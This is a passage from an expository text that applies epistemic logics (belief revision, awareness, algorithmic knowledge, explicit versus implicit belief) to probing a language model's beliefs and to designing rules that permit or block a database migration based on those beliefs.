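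An analyst could run this test on a language model by adding one log entry at a time to its prompt and probing the model after each. The model might not satisfy Booth and Nittka's assumptions, but the analyst can detect this from the data. For example, under these assumptions, no state explains an agent that receives p and then believes neither p nor ¬p. The assumptions also include closure, so they rule out Table B. Booth and Nittka advise care in using the conclusions and note that other accounts of belief revision deserve study.

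### Choosing by the cause of the failure

Halpern and Pucella recommend choosing a logic according to why the agent is not omniscient. If the agent lacks a concept, they suggest awareness generated by atoms, which covers the standard economic models of unawareness. If the agent lacks computing power and the modeller knows which algorithm it uses, algorithmic knowledge is the natural choice, and it includes Konolige's rules as a special case.

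The modeller often does not know the algorithm. In one example, Alice does not know what method an eavesdropper, Eve, uses to decrypt a message, and needs to know only whether it has worked. Alice can include some worlds where Eve is aware of the message and others where Eve is not, and assign a probability to each group.

Impossible worlds suit an agent who is mistaken about what is possible, such as someone who thinks a given number may or may not be prime. A modeller who knows that the number is prime could represent the same person with a single world and an awareness set that omits this fact. Halpern and Pucella regard the awareness structure as the modeller's view of the situation. Impossible worlds are closer to the agent's own view, in which both answers are possible.

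A missing concept could explain Table A's noes for r and ¬r but not Table B's no for q. The experiments on two-step inference suggest limited computation as an explanation, but they do not supply an algorithm, so the analyst is in Alice's position. The analyst could estimate how often the model draws two-step conclusions and use that frequency as the probability that q is in the model's awareness set. This would predict how often the model fails to draw such conclusions but would not explain why.

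The model's behaviour can help show whether it treats an unsafe migration as possible. If it insists on a rollback plan, that is some evidence for an accessible world where p and p→q are true but q is not. But careful engineers make rollback plans even for migrations they believe to be safe, so the analyst would need to compare this behaviour with the model's behaviour when the probe returns a yes for q.

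### A rule that depends on belief

The choice of logic has practical consequences when software acts on an agent's beliefs. Suppose the company adds a rule to its system that permits the migration only if the agent believes q. In Lorini's logic, the rule could refer to either explicit or implicit belief. With Table B's base, {p, p→q}, the agent believes q implicitly but not explicitly, so the rule permits the migration only if it refers to implicit belief. An engineer could also choose an intermediate definition of belief, such as whatever can be derived from the base by modus ponens.

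| Base | Explicit belief | Derivation by modus ponens | Implicit belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table A: p | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| Table B: p, p→q | blocks | permits | permits |
| Table C: p, ¬p | blocks | blocks | permits |

As the last row shows, an agent with a contradictory base implicitly believes everything, so it would satisfy any rule that requires an implicit belief before acting. The system should check that the base is consistent before applying such a rule.

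Errors in the premises also carry over to implicit beliefs. As in the earlier threshold example, q can fall below a threshold that both p and p→q meet, so a company might not want to run the migration on the basis of an implicit belief in q.

Whether explicit or implicit belief is safer depends on the rule. Consider the rule "stop the migration if the agent believes ¬q", and suppose the base contains only ¬r (nobody tested the restore) and q→r (the migration is safe only if somebody did). These two sentences imply ¬q, but the base does not contain it, so the migration stops if the rule uses implicit belief and continues if it uses explicit belief. A cautious engineer would therefore use explicit belief in rules that permit an action and implicit belief in rules that forbid one.

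Requiring explicit belief will sometimes block a safe migration when the model is one inference away from the conclusion. The engineer could then ask the model to write out its reasoning, and probe for q again afterward. The second probe shows whether the model accepts the conclusion once it has considered the premises together, though the result depends on the longer prompt.

### What each check costs

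Looking up a stored sentence is cheap. With a suitable index, the time it takes hardly depends on the size of the base.

The amount of computation a derivation takes depends on the rules and the form of the sentences. Suppose the base contains only atoms and conditionals whose antecedent is an atom or a conjunction of atoms and whose consequent is a single atom. A program can find every atom that follows, in time proportional to the size of the base, by starting from the stored atoms and applying modus ponens until it finds nothing new. An engineer who can write the base this way gets the same answers about atoms as implicit belief would give, with much less computation.

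In general, checking whether the agent implicitly believes q requires testing whether its belief base is satisfiable together with ¬q, which can be slow. Rules about what the agent believes an engineer believes are even harder to check.

A rule that controls a running system needs an answer within a fixed time, so the engineer has to set a time limit for a satisfiability check and decide what happens when it expires. If the system blocks the migration at that point, it permits only migrations that the program can prove safe in time. In practice, the rule then depends on algorithmic knowledge rather than implicit belief, and a faster program could permit a migration that a slower one blocks, even with the same belief base.
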